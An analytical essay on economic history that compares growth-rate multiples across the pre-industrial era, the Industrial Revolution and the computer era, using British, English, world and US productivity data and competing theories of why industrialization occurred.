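Of the three components, frontier growth is the closest to new technology, but it also includes the effect of more machinery and schooling per worker. In Crafts's figures for Britain between 1950 and 1973, output per hour grew 3.7 percent a year. Extra capital accounts for 1.3 points of that, and a better-qualified workforce for almost 0.6. The remaining 1.9 points or so, about half, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained from a given amount of labour, capital and land. Technology also contributed a good deal to population growth, since better medicine and higher crop yields kept more people alive.

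Population growth accounted for most of the growth in total output before 1820, as in Roodman's series. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, Maddison estimates that world population rose fourfold and income per person about 50 percent between 1000 and 1820. By 1998, population was 22 times its level in 1000 and income per person 13 times. These estimates imply that annual population growth rose from 0.17 percent before 1820 to 0.96 percent afterward, a multiple of about 6, while annual growth in income per person rose from 0.05 to 1.2 percent, a multiple of about 25. The growth rate of total output rose by a factor of 10.

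The multiple of 25 is much lower than the 270 obtained by starting in 10,000 BCE, but it still depends on a very small and uncertain earlier growth rate. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, acknowledges that the estimates before 1820 rest on weaker documentation and more conjecture. He puts growth in output per person in Eastern Europe before 1820 at a round 0.1 percent a year. He assumes no growth in France in the second half of the seventeenth century, because of hunger and almost continuous war. He has some independent evidence that Western Europe was getting richer, since the share of its people living in towns of more than 10,000 rose from almost zero in 1000 to 10.6 percent in 1800.

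### The Black Death in the British figures

Britain has much better records, and Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors used them to build annual estimates of output from 1270 to 1870. They estimated production in agriculture, industry and services separately and added up the results. Their series covers England before 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. They found that output per person grew about 0.2 percent a year on average over the five centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

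Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended the series to 1913 and fitted a line to it whose slope could change at a few dates. Their estimates for the trend in output per person are:

- before 1663: 0.03 percent a year
- 1663 to 1707: 0.84 percent
- 1707 to 1822: 0.27 percent
- 1822 to 1913: 1.03 percent

They also allowed the level to jump when the Black Death struck in the mid-fourteenth century. The plague killed nearly half the population, and output per person rose by about 36 percent within a few years.

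This jump greatly affects the multiple. Growth of 0.07 percent a year, the rate Clancy uses, adds up to a rise of about 32 percent over four centuries. That is slightly less than the jump Crafts and Mills attribute to the plague, so it is doubtful whether Clancy's old era had much growth apart from that jump. Using the trend of 0.03 percent (0.026 before rounding) instead gives a multiple of about 40. But the trend's margin of error runs from 0.00 to 0.06 percent, so the multiple could be as low as 17 and has no upper limit.

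The average of 0.2 percent also comes largely from two short episodes. Output per person grew by a factor of about 2.6 between 1270 and 1770. On the Crafts and Mills estimates, the Black Death accounts for about a third of that growth, measured in logarithms, and the 44 years after 1663 account for somewhat more than a third. Comparing 1.03 percent with the 0.2 percent average gives a multiple of only 5, and comparing it with the trend for 1707 to 1822 gives 4. The same series therefore supports multiples of 4, 5 and 40.

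Crafts and Mills chose the dates of the trend breaks by eye, guided by the account by Broadberry and his co-authors, and then tested whether the slopes differed. The breaks are therefore not independent evidence of when growth changed. Crafts and Mills also assumed the output estimates were reliable. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who estimated English output from incomes instead of production, found that incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. If he is right, the earlier growth rate was about zero and the multiple cannot be computed.

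### Inferring productivity from wages and population

Output per person can be a misleading measure of productivity where land is scarce, because a plague raises it and a baby boom lowers it even if productivity stays the same. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) tried to remove this effect and estimate English productivity directly from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured economic series over such a long period.

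Their starting point is that when more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less, so wages fall. In logarithms,

w = constant + a − αl

where w is the real wage, a is productivity, l is the number of workers, and α measures how strongly crowding reduces wages. With an estimate of α, one can solve for a in every decade.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the Black Death, which changed the population suddenly and for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they found that α was about 0.70, meaning that a 10 percent fall in population raised wages by about 7 percent. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague.

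England's history before 1600 fits this relationship well, without assuming any change in productivity. Population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as population recovered. By 1630 England had almost the same population and the same wages as in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown in between. After that, population and wages began to rise together.

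Bouscasse and colleagues fixed one change in productivity growth at 1810 and searched for an earlier one between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date for the earlier change is 1600, but the estimate is uncertain. In their simplest model, there is a 60 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680. Patrick Wallis and colleagues found that the share of English workers in agriculture began a long fall around 1600, which also supports an early start.

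How much productivity growth rose after 1810 depends on the model. The table gives growth per decade in three versions.

| Model | Before 1600 (% a decade) | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 | Multiple at 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| With capital | 0 | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| With capital and a falling role for land | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the third version. Before steam power, England got most of its energy from working animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land. Coal removed that constraint. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, and coal supplied almost all of the increase. Using data on rents and capital, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's share in determining output fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860.

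This matters because the English population was growing extremely fast. If land had remained as important as before, wages should have collapsed, and only a huge rise in productivity could explain why they rose. If land was becoming less important, a modest rise in productivity is enough. Output growth speeds up by the same amount in either case, and the models differ only in whether the extra growth comes from productivity or from a change in the structure of the economy. Steam power is a technology, so anyone who wants the multiple to reflect all technical change has some reason to prefer the higher figures.

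The productivity multiple is undefined relative to the centuries before 1600, because estimated productivity growth in that period is zero. But world population growth between 1200 and 1500 implies productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is well within the estimate's margin of error. If that is the old rate, the multiple is about 12 in the preferred version and 48 in the simplest one.

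The method mainly assumes that wages reflected what an additional worker produced and that the amount of work done rose in line with population. But people seem to have worked many more days a year in 1800 than after the Black Death, though historians disagree about how many more. Allowing for this raises the preferred estimates to 3 percent a decade before 1810 and 6 percent afterwards, and lowers the multiple to 2. Different wage and population series give similar results. The disagreement with Clark is larger. His productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series that created a false drop of about a fifth between the 1540s and the 1550s.

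De Long applies a similar correction to the whole world in Conversations with Tyler's *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress (Ep. 172)*. He measures technological growth by adding half of population growth to growth in income per person, which amounts to setting α at 0.5 in the wage equation. He gets about 1.7 percent a year for 1870 to 1913, four times the average for the century before 1870.

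### Why the change was gradual

Economic historians used to think British growth jumped around 1800. The standard estimates came from a 1962 book by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. On their figures, British output grew 2.7 percent a year between 1801 and 1830, and total factor productivity grew 1.3 percent a year, up from 0.2 percent in the late eighteenth century.

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these figures sharply downwards, and they restated their case in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). Deane and Cole had started from incomes in current prices and corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index, which exaggerated growth in the early nineteenth century. Production estimates by Broadberry and his co-authors support the revision and suggest that growth in the first three decades of the century was slightly slower still. In the data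 Crafts now uses, output grew 1.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, and total factor productivity grew only 0.2 percent a year.

| Period | British output (% a year) | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
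| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.68 |

By these figures, productivity growth barely sped up in the classic years of the Industrial Revolution, and its fastest pace before the twentieth century came roughly a century after 1760. Output growth did speed up, but mostly because more people worked longer hours with more capital.

The revision also affected the estimates for earlier centuries. Historians know the level of output in the mid-nineteenth century fairly well, so slower growth before then implies a higher starting point. Replacing annual growth of 2.7 percent with 1.6 percent between 1800 and 1830 means that output in 1800 was nearly 40 percent higher than Deane and Cole's figures imply. Britain must have grown more before industrialization to reach that level. The multiple is therefore smaller both because growth during industrialization was slower and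 because growth before it was faster.

Growth was slow despite spectacular inventions because the inventions at first affected a small part of the economy. Crafts estimated that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Industry changed faster than the rest of the economy. Crafts and Mills find that trend growth in industrial production per person rose from 0.63 percent a year between 1663 and 1822 to 1.62 percent afterwards. Drawing on later research on employment, Crafts reports in a 2014 paper that Britain was already more industrialized in the mid-eighteenth century than he and others had assumed, so productivity in industry grew faster than they had estimated but still more slowly than earlier writers claimed.

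A second wave of innovation, based on electricity, the internal combustion engine and chemicals, followed after about 1870 and appears most clearly in the United States. American total factor productivity grew 0.4 percent a year between 1855 and 1890, 1.3 percent between 1890 and 1905, and 1.5 percent between 1905 and 1927, according to figures Crafts takes from Moses Abramovitz and Paul David. Britain did not match this acceleration, and its productivity growth peaked later, at 2.4 percent a year between 1950 and 1973.

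Halperin summarizes the acceleration as a series of steps, from 0.01 percent a year to 0.1 percent around 1750, 1 percent around 1870 and 2 percent today. These round numbers leave out a lot of variation, and British output per person was growing 1 percent a year well before 1870. But they raise the question of whether there was one acceleration or several. A British series that ends in 1913 includes the effect of steam but very little of electricity's. If Clancy's new era had the modern American rate of 2 percent instead of Britain's 1.02 percent, his multiple would be 29.

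### When the new era begins

A later start for the industrial era gives a higher multiple, as with the break dates in Roodman's series. The table uses a fixed pre-industrial growth rate for each measure: Hanson's 0.077 percent for world output, and the 1700 to 1760 rate of 0.25 percent for British output per hour. The data for world growth come from Roodman's series and run to 2019, with the 1760 figure interpolated. The data for British growth come from Crafts and run to 2016. They leave out the periods around the two world wars and have breaks at 1830 and 1873 instead of 1820 and 1870.

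| Start of new era | World output (% a year) | Multiple | British output per hour (% a year) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 1.9 | 25 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 1820 | 2.3 | 30 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 1870 | 2.8 | 36 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 1950 | 3.8 | 49 | 2.4 | 10 |

Moving the start from 1760 to 1950 doubles both multiples. There is a reasonable case for each of four start dates. Historians traditionally date the first industrial inventions from about 1760, world income began to accelerate after 1820, the second wave of innovation began around 1870, and growth was fastest after 1950. Starting in 1950 is the hardest to defend as a measure of the Industrial Revolution, because it leaves almost two centuries of industrialization out of both eras, and because much of the faster growth after 1950 came from population growth and catch-up.

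Here too, the choice of old era matters more. In the table below, the multiple is 2.5 to 4 when the old era is the century or two just before the new one, and 10 or more when the old era reaches back to the Middle Ages or earlier.

| Unit | Place | Old era | New era | Rates (% a year) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (Hanson) | World | 7,000 years before industry | Rate now approached | 0.077 to 4.6 | 60 |
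| Total output (OECD) | World | 1000–1820 | 1820–1998 | 0.22 to 2.2 | 10 |
| Output per person (OECD) | World | 1000–1820 | 1820–1998 | 0.05 to 1.2 | 25 |
| Technology (De Long) | World | 1770–1870 | 1870–1913 | 0.4 to 1.7 | 4 |
| Output per person (Clancy) | Britain | 1252–1652 | 1850–1913 | 0.07 to 1.02 | 15 |
| Output per person (Crafts and Mills) | Britain | 1270–1663, without the plague jump | 1822–1913 | 0.026 to 1.03 | 40 |
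| Output per person (Crafts and Mills) | Britain | 1707–1822 | 1822–1913 | 0.27 to 1.03 | 4 |
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | England | 1250–1600 | 1810–1860 | 0 to 0.5 | undefined |
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | England | 1600–1810 | 1810–1860 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.5 |

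## The Industrial Revolution: what economists credit

English productivity seems to have begun growing around 1600 and to have sped up after about 1810. An explanation of the Industrial Revolution has to account for at least one of these changes, and for why growth then continued, when earlier spells of growth had ended in stagnation. Most leading theories explain only part of this. Economists proposed nearly all of them before there was good evidence for the date of 1600, and some are hard to reconcile with it.

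### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) attributes the Industrial Revolution to prices. Labour was expensive in Britain, while capital and coal were cheap, so machines that replaced workers with capital and fuel became profitable there first. Developing these machines took years of costly experiment, which made sense only if enough buyers would profit from using them.

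In a summary on VoxEU, Allen traces both the high wages and the cheap coal to foreign trade. London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700, which raised the demand for labour and made firewood scarce. By the end of the sixteenth century, heat from wood cost twice as much as heat from coal, and it was profitable to ship coal down the coast from Northumberland. Engineers later made the new machines cheaper to run, until they were profitable abroad too. Steam engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and 2 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth.

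Allen's most detailed evidence concerns the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine on which one worker could spin several threads at once. James Hargreaves perfected it in the late 1760s, and an official in French service smuggled one into France in 1771. By the late 1780s England had more than 20,000 jennies and France had 900. To explain the difference, Allen calculated the annual return r on buying one:

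price of jenny = sum over 10 years of (wages saved − maintenance) / (1 + r)^t

where t is the year. He assumed that a jenny tripled a spinner's output and that she used it for 40 percent of a full day on 250 days a year, which saved 67 days' wages annually. The return was 38 percent in England, 2.5 percent in France and negative in India. He assumed that buyers wanted at least 15 percent.

Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, repeated the calculation with English and French prices swapped. The table gives the annual return in percent, with prices in old pence (d).

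| | English jenny (840d) | French jenny (1,450d) |
|---|---|---|
| English wage (6.25d a day) | 38 | 13.5 |
| French wage (4.66d a day) | 24 | 2.5 |

The price of the machine mattered more than the wage. At the English price, a jenny would have been worth buying even at French wages, but at the French price it would not quite have been worth buying even at English wages. Crafts also found that, on Allen's figures, the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves invented it. The French result is also fragile, because the return in France rises from 2.5 to 18 percent if spinners used the machine for half the day on 300 days a year. Cheap coal was irrelevant to the jenny, which people turned by hand.

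Other historians doubt that English spinners earned high wages. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 records of hand spinners' earnings. Most spinners produced less than half a pound of fibre a day. Allen had used a figure of one pound, which contemporaries wrote that a sturdy woman could spin. Spinners' wages were low and did not rise sharply in the mid-eighteenth century.

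Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, objected that the records in an earlier version of Humphries and Schneider's work mix full-time and part-time spinners. Many records also come from spinning schools and charities, which took in people because they could not yet spin or could not support themselves. Wool, the fibre with the most records, has only 60 observations between 1570 and 1730. Humphries and Schneider answered with a larger dataset, in which neither wages nor piece rates followed a path that could explain the invention of the spinning jenny. The piece rates are the stronger evidence because merchants usually paid by weight, so the labour cost of a pound of yarn does not depend on how many hours the spinner worked.

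A similar dispute concerns builders, whose pay underlies most international comparisons. Judy Stephenson argues in the Economic History Society's *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets* that London labourers received about 25 percent less than the standard series shows. Her *Mistaken wages* (2019) concludes that English wages were no higher than elsewhere in Europe. Allen (2019), in *Real wages once more*, rejects the correction and adds that it would not change England's position in the world.

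On the second point he is at least partly right. In Allen's *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (2013), London labourers earned three times a bare subsistence income between 1700 and 1760, while Italian labourers earned just enough to subsist. Cutting the London wage by a quarter would still leave it at more than twice the Italian wage, though it could erase England's lead over its richer neighbours. A bigger problem for the theory is that the cotton industry mechanized in northern England, where the same figures put labourers' earnings at only one and a half times subsistence, half the London level.

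### Skilled hands and useful knowledge

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) argue that English industry moved north because the north had skilled metalworkers as well as low wages. They compared the share of men working in textiles in 1831 across England's 41 counties. To measure earlier skills, they counted mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census, most of whom would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. These skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together account for 70 percent of the variation in textile employment between counties. Having 1 percent more skilled workers was associated with about 2 percent more textile employment, and 1 percent higher wages with about 6 percent less. Literacy, local banks and nearby coal had almost no predictive power.

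By the 1790s the mills might have been attracting mechanics, so Kelly and his colleagues also predicted each county's skills from the mid-eighteenth-century cost of becoming an apprentice watchmaker, which should have been lower where skilled metalworkers were plentiful. The results barely changed. A comparison between English counties still can't refute Allen's claim about countries, since even low English wages might have been high by European standards. But Kelly and his colleagues report that unskilled labour was no cheaper in France than in England once they allow for English workers' higher productivity, and that highly skilled labour was considerably cheaper in England.

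The history of particular machines supports them. James Watt built an experimental steam engine in Scotland in 1768, but its poorly fitting cylinder held him back until he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham in 1774. Jacques de Vaucanson invented an important type of lathe in France around 1750, forty years before English and American inventors did, but nobody in France developed it further. Roots of Progress describes the same difficulty with the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. The idea appears in English royal documents from 1636, but early machines bruised the grain or broke, and in 1800 one writer credited almost all the threshing machines in England to a single workman.

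Joel Mokyr, who co-wrote the county study, won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for a broader theory in which skill is one ingredient. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), he distinguishes propositional knowledge, which explains why something works, from prescriptive knowledge, the instructions for making it work. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen knew what worked but not why, and natural philosophers' theories had little connection to the crafts. People therefore wasted effort on hopeless projects such as making gold by alchemy, and a successful invention rarely led to another.

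Precise measurement and controlled experiments brought the two kinds of knowledge together in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Understanding atmospheric pressure helped engineers improve the steam engine, and understanding how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped steelmakers. Mokyr also credits a culture that expected improvement and institutions that made it harder for established interests to block new methods.

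Crafts recounts that Allen studied 79 inventors and found that about half had some connection to Enlightenment science. These connections were common in steam but uncommon in textiles and metals, which mattered much more to the economy. French theorists were also ahead of the British. Kelly and his co-authors describe a French engineering textbook of 1790 whose chapter on steam engines was better than anything available in English, and they credit Britain's mechanics for its industrial lead.

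Mokyr's theory does not depend on famous inventors, however. Most gains in productivity came from small improvements by anonymous craftsmen, and Crafts points out that because they are anonymous, the Enlightenment's influence on them is almost impossible to measure. Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied skilled workmen who left a record. More than 40 percent never took out a patent, and many published their work and joined debates about technology. This shows that the better-known craftsmen were interested in ideas, but not how much those ideas improved their machines.

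Crediting skill also does not explain why Britain had so much skill. Mokyr (2021) points to apprenticeship as the main source of technical training. Kelly and his co-authors add weak guilds, which let growing trades take on more apprentices, and a large middle class that bought watches and fine metal goods. They see the Industrial Revolution as the outcome of centuries of slow accumulation, and deny that skills and low wages simply "caused" it.

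### Parliament and property after 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced one king with another and gained lasting power over the Crown. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this made growth possible by securing property. Once Parliament, the Crown and the common law courts shared power, people could invest without fearing that a king would seize the proceeds.

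A recent restatement, Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood's *How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs* (Works in Progress, 2026), nearly reverses the argument about property. They argue that property rights had been too strong and too tangled. Many people had claims on the same land, and anyone who wanted to drain a field or build a road needed them all to agree. Continental monarchs tried to reform such arrangements but failed because landowners did not trust them. In France, for example, the Parlement of Paris refused to register Turgot's reforms in 1776. English landowners controlled the legislature, so they could reorganize property without fearing they would lose out.

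The best evidence for this version is the volume of legislation. Crafts cites a count by Dan Bogart and Gary Richardson in which acts reorganizing property rights rose from about 25 a year in the 1720s to 175 a year in the 1820s. Parliament also authorized turnpikes, roads whose tolls paid for their upkeep. Bogart estimates that road freight charges fell by about 40 percent between 1750 and 1820. Cheaper transport let the north buy food from elsewhere and specialize in manufacturing, so Parliament may have contributed to the growth of skills that Kelly and his co-authors describe.

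The main objection to crediting the Glorious Revolution of 1688 is timing. In the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, English productivity had already risen 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. It then grew 4.5 percent a decade from 1680 to 1810, hardly faster than the 4.2 percent a decade of the four decades before 1680. In the output series of Crafts and Mills, trend growth also picks up before 1688, in 1663, and it slows after 1707. The evidence on when growth began isn't conclusive, though estimates from the fuller models strongly support 1600. If that date is right, the events of 1688 cannot have started English growth. They may still have helped it continue, and most of the property acts came late enough to have contributed to the acceleration after 1810.

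Parliament did not reliably act for the general good either. Crafts notes that it kept the Corn Laws, which protected landowners from imported grain, until 1846. It also refused to fund primary schools and regulated the railways badly.

Several other developments fit a start around 1600 better. Bouscasse and his co-authors mention Henry VIII's confiscation of monastic land, the spread of printing and literacy, and the growing security of small farmers on their land. Atlantic trade is another candidate. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that it enriched merchants, who then fought for secure property rights in the Civil War and in 1688. In their account, better institutions were partly a result of growth. But Bouscasse and his co-authors find no large increase in growth immediately after either event, so it is unclear how much the merchants' victory contributed to growth.

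### Land, coal and colonies

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz emphasized land. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as western Europe until well into the eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped this shortage, he argued, because accessible coal replaced firewood and plantations in the Americas, worked by enslaved people, supplied cotton and sugar. He estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture.

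Differences in technology support the part of Pomeranz's account about fuel. As Allen describes on VoxEU, English potters used cheap kilns that let much of the heat escape, while potters in China, where energy cost far more, built expensive ones that passed the heat through a series of chambers. Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate that land became less important in England after 1760, which also fits Pomeranz's account.

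But coal did little to power the first factories. Steam powered at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton spinning in 1800. Kelly and his co-authors cite estimates that water supplied 70 percent of Britain's industrial power that year and coal 20 percent, and that coal did not overtake water until around 1830. They think coal mattered earlier as a source of heat. Ironworkers, brassmakers and toolmakers gathered where coal was cheap and built up skills that machine builders later needed.

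London's switch to coal for heating fits with growth starting around 1600, while coal-fired steam power fits the growth of the mid-nineteenth century. American cotton came too late to start English growth, but it let the textile industry expand far beyond what British land could have supplied. Colonies alone were clearly not enough, since Mokyr points out that Spain had more of them than Britain.

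### Smaller families and more schooling

Oded Galor's unified growth theory is meant to explain Malthusian stagnation, the Industrial Revolution and modern growth with a single model. A larger population slowly produces better technology. Eventually technology changes so quickly that education becomes more valuable, because educated workers cope better with new methods. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on each. The better-educated workforce speeds up technical progress, and smaller families stop population growth from absorbing the gains.

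This fits well with the late nineteenth century, when family size fell and mass schooling spread across much of western Europe, but poorly with the early Industrial Revolution. England's population was then growing extremely fast, and Kelly and his co-authors cite research showing that average years of schooling rose little or not at all. Apprenticeship was also a form of education, and in their model parents spend more on training their sons as skilled wages rise. But nothing suggests that families had fewer children to pay for it.

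Crafts objects more generally that unified growth theory explains the Industrial Revolution away by treating it as essentially an effect of scale or as the outcome of a Darwinian selection process. A theory in which technology improves automatically as population grows can account for an eventual acceleration, but it explains little about why the breakthrough came in Britain or what the inventors did.

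### Why growth did not fade

Medieval Europe had important inventions, including the heavy plough and the windmill, but no lasting rise in its growth rate. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the 2025 prize, built a mathematical model in 1992 that shows how growth can continue indefinitely through a process they called creative destruction. A company that invents a better product can patent it and charge more than it costs to make. Those profits give rivals a reason to invent something better still, and when one succeeds, the first company loses its market. But the knowledge behind the old product survives, and the next inventor builds on it.

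A company spends more on research the longer it expects to keep its lead, but more research by all companies shortens each one's lead. When these two effects balance, the economy grows at a steady average rate even though individual companies keep failing. According to the Nobel Prize account, more than 10 percent of US companies close every year and about as many open.

The model explains sustained growth at a steady rate. For growth to speed up, something has to change the balance, such as cheaper research or weaker resistance to new products. Crafts interprets Mokyr's Enlightenment as a change of this kind, one that made the whole economy more favourable to innovation. Such a change could raise the growth rate permanently without ever happening again.

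### A removed barrier or a repeatable feedback

Projections of future growth depend on whether the cause of the Industrial Revolution could operate again. If the revolution happened because some obstacle disappeared, the growth rate rose to a new level and had no further reason to rise. Another acceleration would require removing another obstacle, and the first growth multiple would not help predict the size of the second. But if growth produces more knowledge, skilled workers and money for research, and these in turn speed up growth, the growth rate can keep rising without any new cause.

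Most of the explanations contain some of each, in very different proportions.

| Explanation | One-time change | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions after 1688 | Landowners gain the power to reorganize property | Weak: richer merchants demand further reform |
| Coal and colonies | Land stops limiting fuel and fibre | Weak: steam pumps make deeper coal mines possible |
| High wages and cheap coal | Trade gives Britain unusual prices | Moderate: machines raise wages, which makes further machines pay |
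| Skilled craftsmen | Better transport lets the north specialize | Strong: new industries train more skilled workers |
| Useful knowledge | Resistance to new methods weakens | Strong: better theories lead to better instruments, which improve theories |
| Smaller, better-educated families | Birth rates fall | Strong: technology rewards education, which improves technology |

The feedback through wages may have been slow to start. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025) cites Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. Kelly et al. think the national average is misleading. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose 80 to 90 percent in the industrializing counties and 15 to 25 percent in the agricultural ones, while prices rose about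 50 percent. Real wages therefore rose by a fifth or more in the industrial counties and fell by about a fifth in the agricultural ones. If these figures are right, the incentive to save labour was growing in the places that built the machines.

Jason Crawford's essay for Roots of Progress takes the feedback view furthest. He argues that investment, science, transport, markets and institutions all strengthen one another, so growth was bound to be slow for a very long time and then speed up. On this view, the Industrial Revolution needs no special trigger. Crawford's account resembles Michael Kremer's model, in which more people produce more ideas and better ideas support more people. The weakness of Crawford's account is that almost any history of gradual acceleration would fit it, including one with several unrelated causes.

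The falling importance of land is the clearest evidence that part of the acceleration was a one-time change. When Bouscasse et al. account for it, their estimate of English productivity growth after 1810 falls by about two-thirds. On their figures, that share of what looks like faster technical progress came from the economy becoming less constrained by land. An economy that no longer depends much on land has little more to gain this way.

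The remaining third could reflect feedback, a removed barrier or both, and economists have no accepted way to divide it between the two. Crafts expects Allen's and Mokyr's theories to prove complementary, with prices making certain machines worth developing and the Enlightenment making people better at developing them. He also notes that nobody can directly observe how favourable an economy is to innovation.

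Growth since 1870 is evidence against a simple feedback. Science, research spending and the number of skilled workers have all expanded greatly, yet output per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, so either the feedback weakened or something offset it.

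## The information revolution: a multiple close to one

Growth in American output per person stayed near 2 percent a year while electricity, cars and then computers changed how people worked and lived. Of these technologies, computers provide the best test of whether a revolution multiplies growth, because official statistics cover their entire spread. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, personal computers followed in the early 1980s, and businesses adopted the internet in the 1990s.

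### Output per hour since 1947

Economists usually look for the effect of computers in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which leaves out changes in population and in how much people work. The table shows how fast labour productivity grew in American businesses outside farming. The later figures come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the earlier ones from an older bureau table and a presentation by the economist Daniel Sichel based on the bureau's data.

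| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 1974–1995 | 1.6 | 43 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.2 | 22 |
| 2004–2019 | 1.5 | 46 |
| 2019–2026 | 2.2 | 32 |
| 1947–2026 | 2.2 | 32 |

Labor productivity growth was twice its earlier rate for nine years and then fell back. If it had stayed at 3.2 percent, Americans would now produce almost 40 percent more per hour. Growth has picked up since 2019, and The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend at 2.5 percent, which would rival the years from 1997 to 2005 if it lasted. But over the whole period since 2019, including whatever AI has added, growth has only matched its average since 1947.

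As with farming and industry, the growth multiple depends on which eras one compares.

| Old era | New era | Rates (% a year) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1974–1995 | 1995–2026 | 1.6 to 2.15 | 1.3 |
| 1947–1995 | 1995–2026 | 2.2 to 2.15 | 1.0 |
| 1947–1973 | 1973–2026 | 2.8 to 1.9 | 0.7 |

The multiple of 2 is too high because it compares the best nine years with an unusually weak period. Productivity growth had slowed sharply after 1973, and *The Sources of the Productivity Rebound and the Manufacturing Employment Puzzle* (Nordhaus, 2005) found that growth after 1995 only matched the pace of 1948 to 1973. The multiple of 0.7 is too low because its new era opens with two slow decades in which businesses still had few computers. A multiple of 1.0 is the fairest summary, since it compares long periods that each contain fast and slow decades.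 Going back further gives much the same answer, as *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) put average growth in output per hour since 1889 at 2.25 percent a year.

Hanson's multiples for farming and industry use total output, and on that measure computers look even less impressive. Total output in private nonfarm business grew 4.0 percent a year between 1990 and 2000 but only 2.8 percent between 2000 and 2007, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Output per hour grew faster in the second period, but hours worked almost stopped growing.

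### What growth accounting credits to computers

Growth accounting splits growth among the inputs that produced it. Robert Solow pioneered the method in 1957. It assumes that if an input earns, say, 5 percent of all income, then 1 percent more of that input raises output by 0.05 percent. For output per hour, the split is

growth in output per hour = sum over types of capital of (income share × growth in capital per hour) + labour's income share × growth in workers' skills + growth in total factor productivity

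The last term, TFP, is whatever growth remains after the others, so it includes better technology and organisation but also errors in the data.

Oliner and Sichel (2000) applied this method to computers in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. Nobody records how much income an office computer earns, so they worked out what it would have to earn for a company to want to buy it. In 1997, capital in general earned a net return of about 4 percent. A personal computer depreciated by about 30 percent a year and lost another 34 percent because prices of new machines kept falling. It therefore had to earn 68 percent of its value in a year to match other investments.

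The income share of computers is that return times the value of all the computers in use, divided by total income. In the early 1990s, computer hardware's share was 1.4 percent. The stock of hardware was growing about 17 percent a year, so it added 0.014 × 17, or about a quarter of a percentage point, to annual growth. Software and communication equipment brought the total for information technology (IT) to about half a point.

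Between 1996 and 1999 the total was 1.1 points, because falling prices encouraged companies to buy far more equipment. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the price of memory chips, for a given level of performance, fell by a factor of about 27,000 between 1974 and 1996.

Computers also add to growth when companies get better at making them. Oliner and Sichel estimated this effect from prices. If chip prices collapse while wages and material prices stay the same, chip makers must be getting much more output from the same inputs, or they would go out of business.

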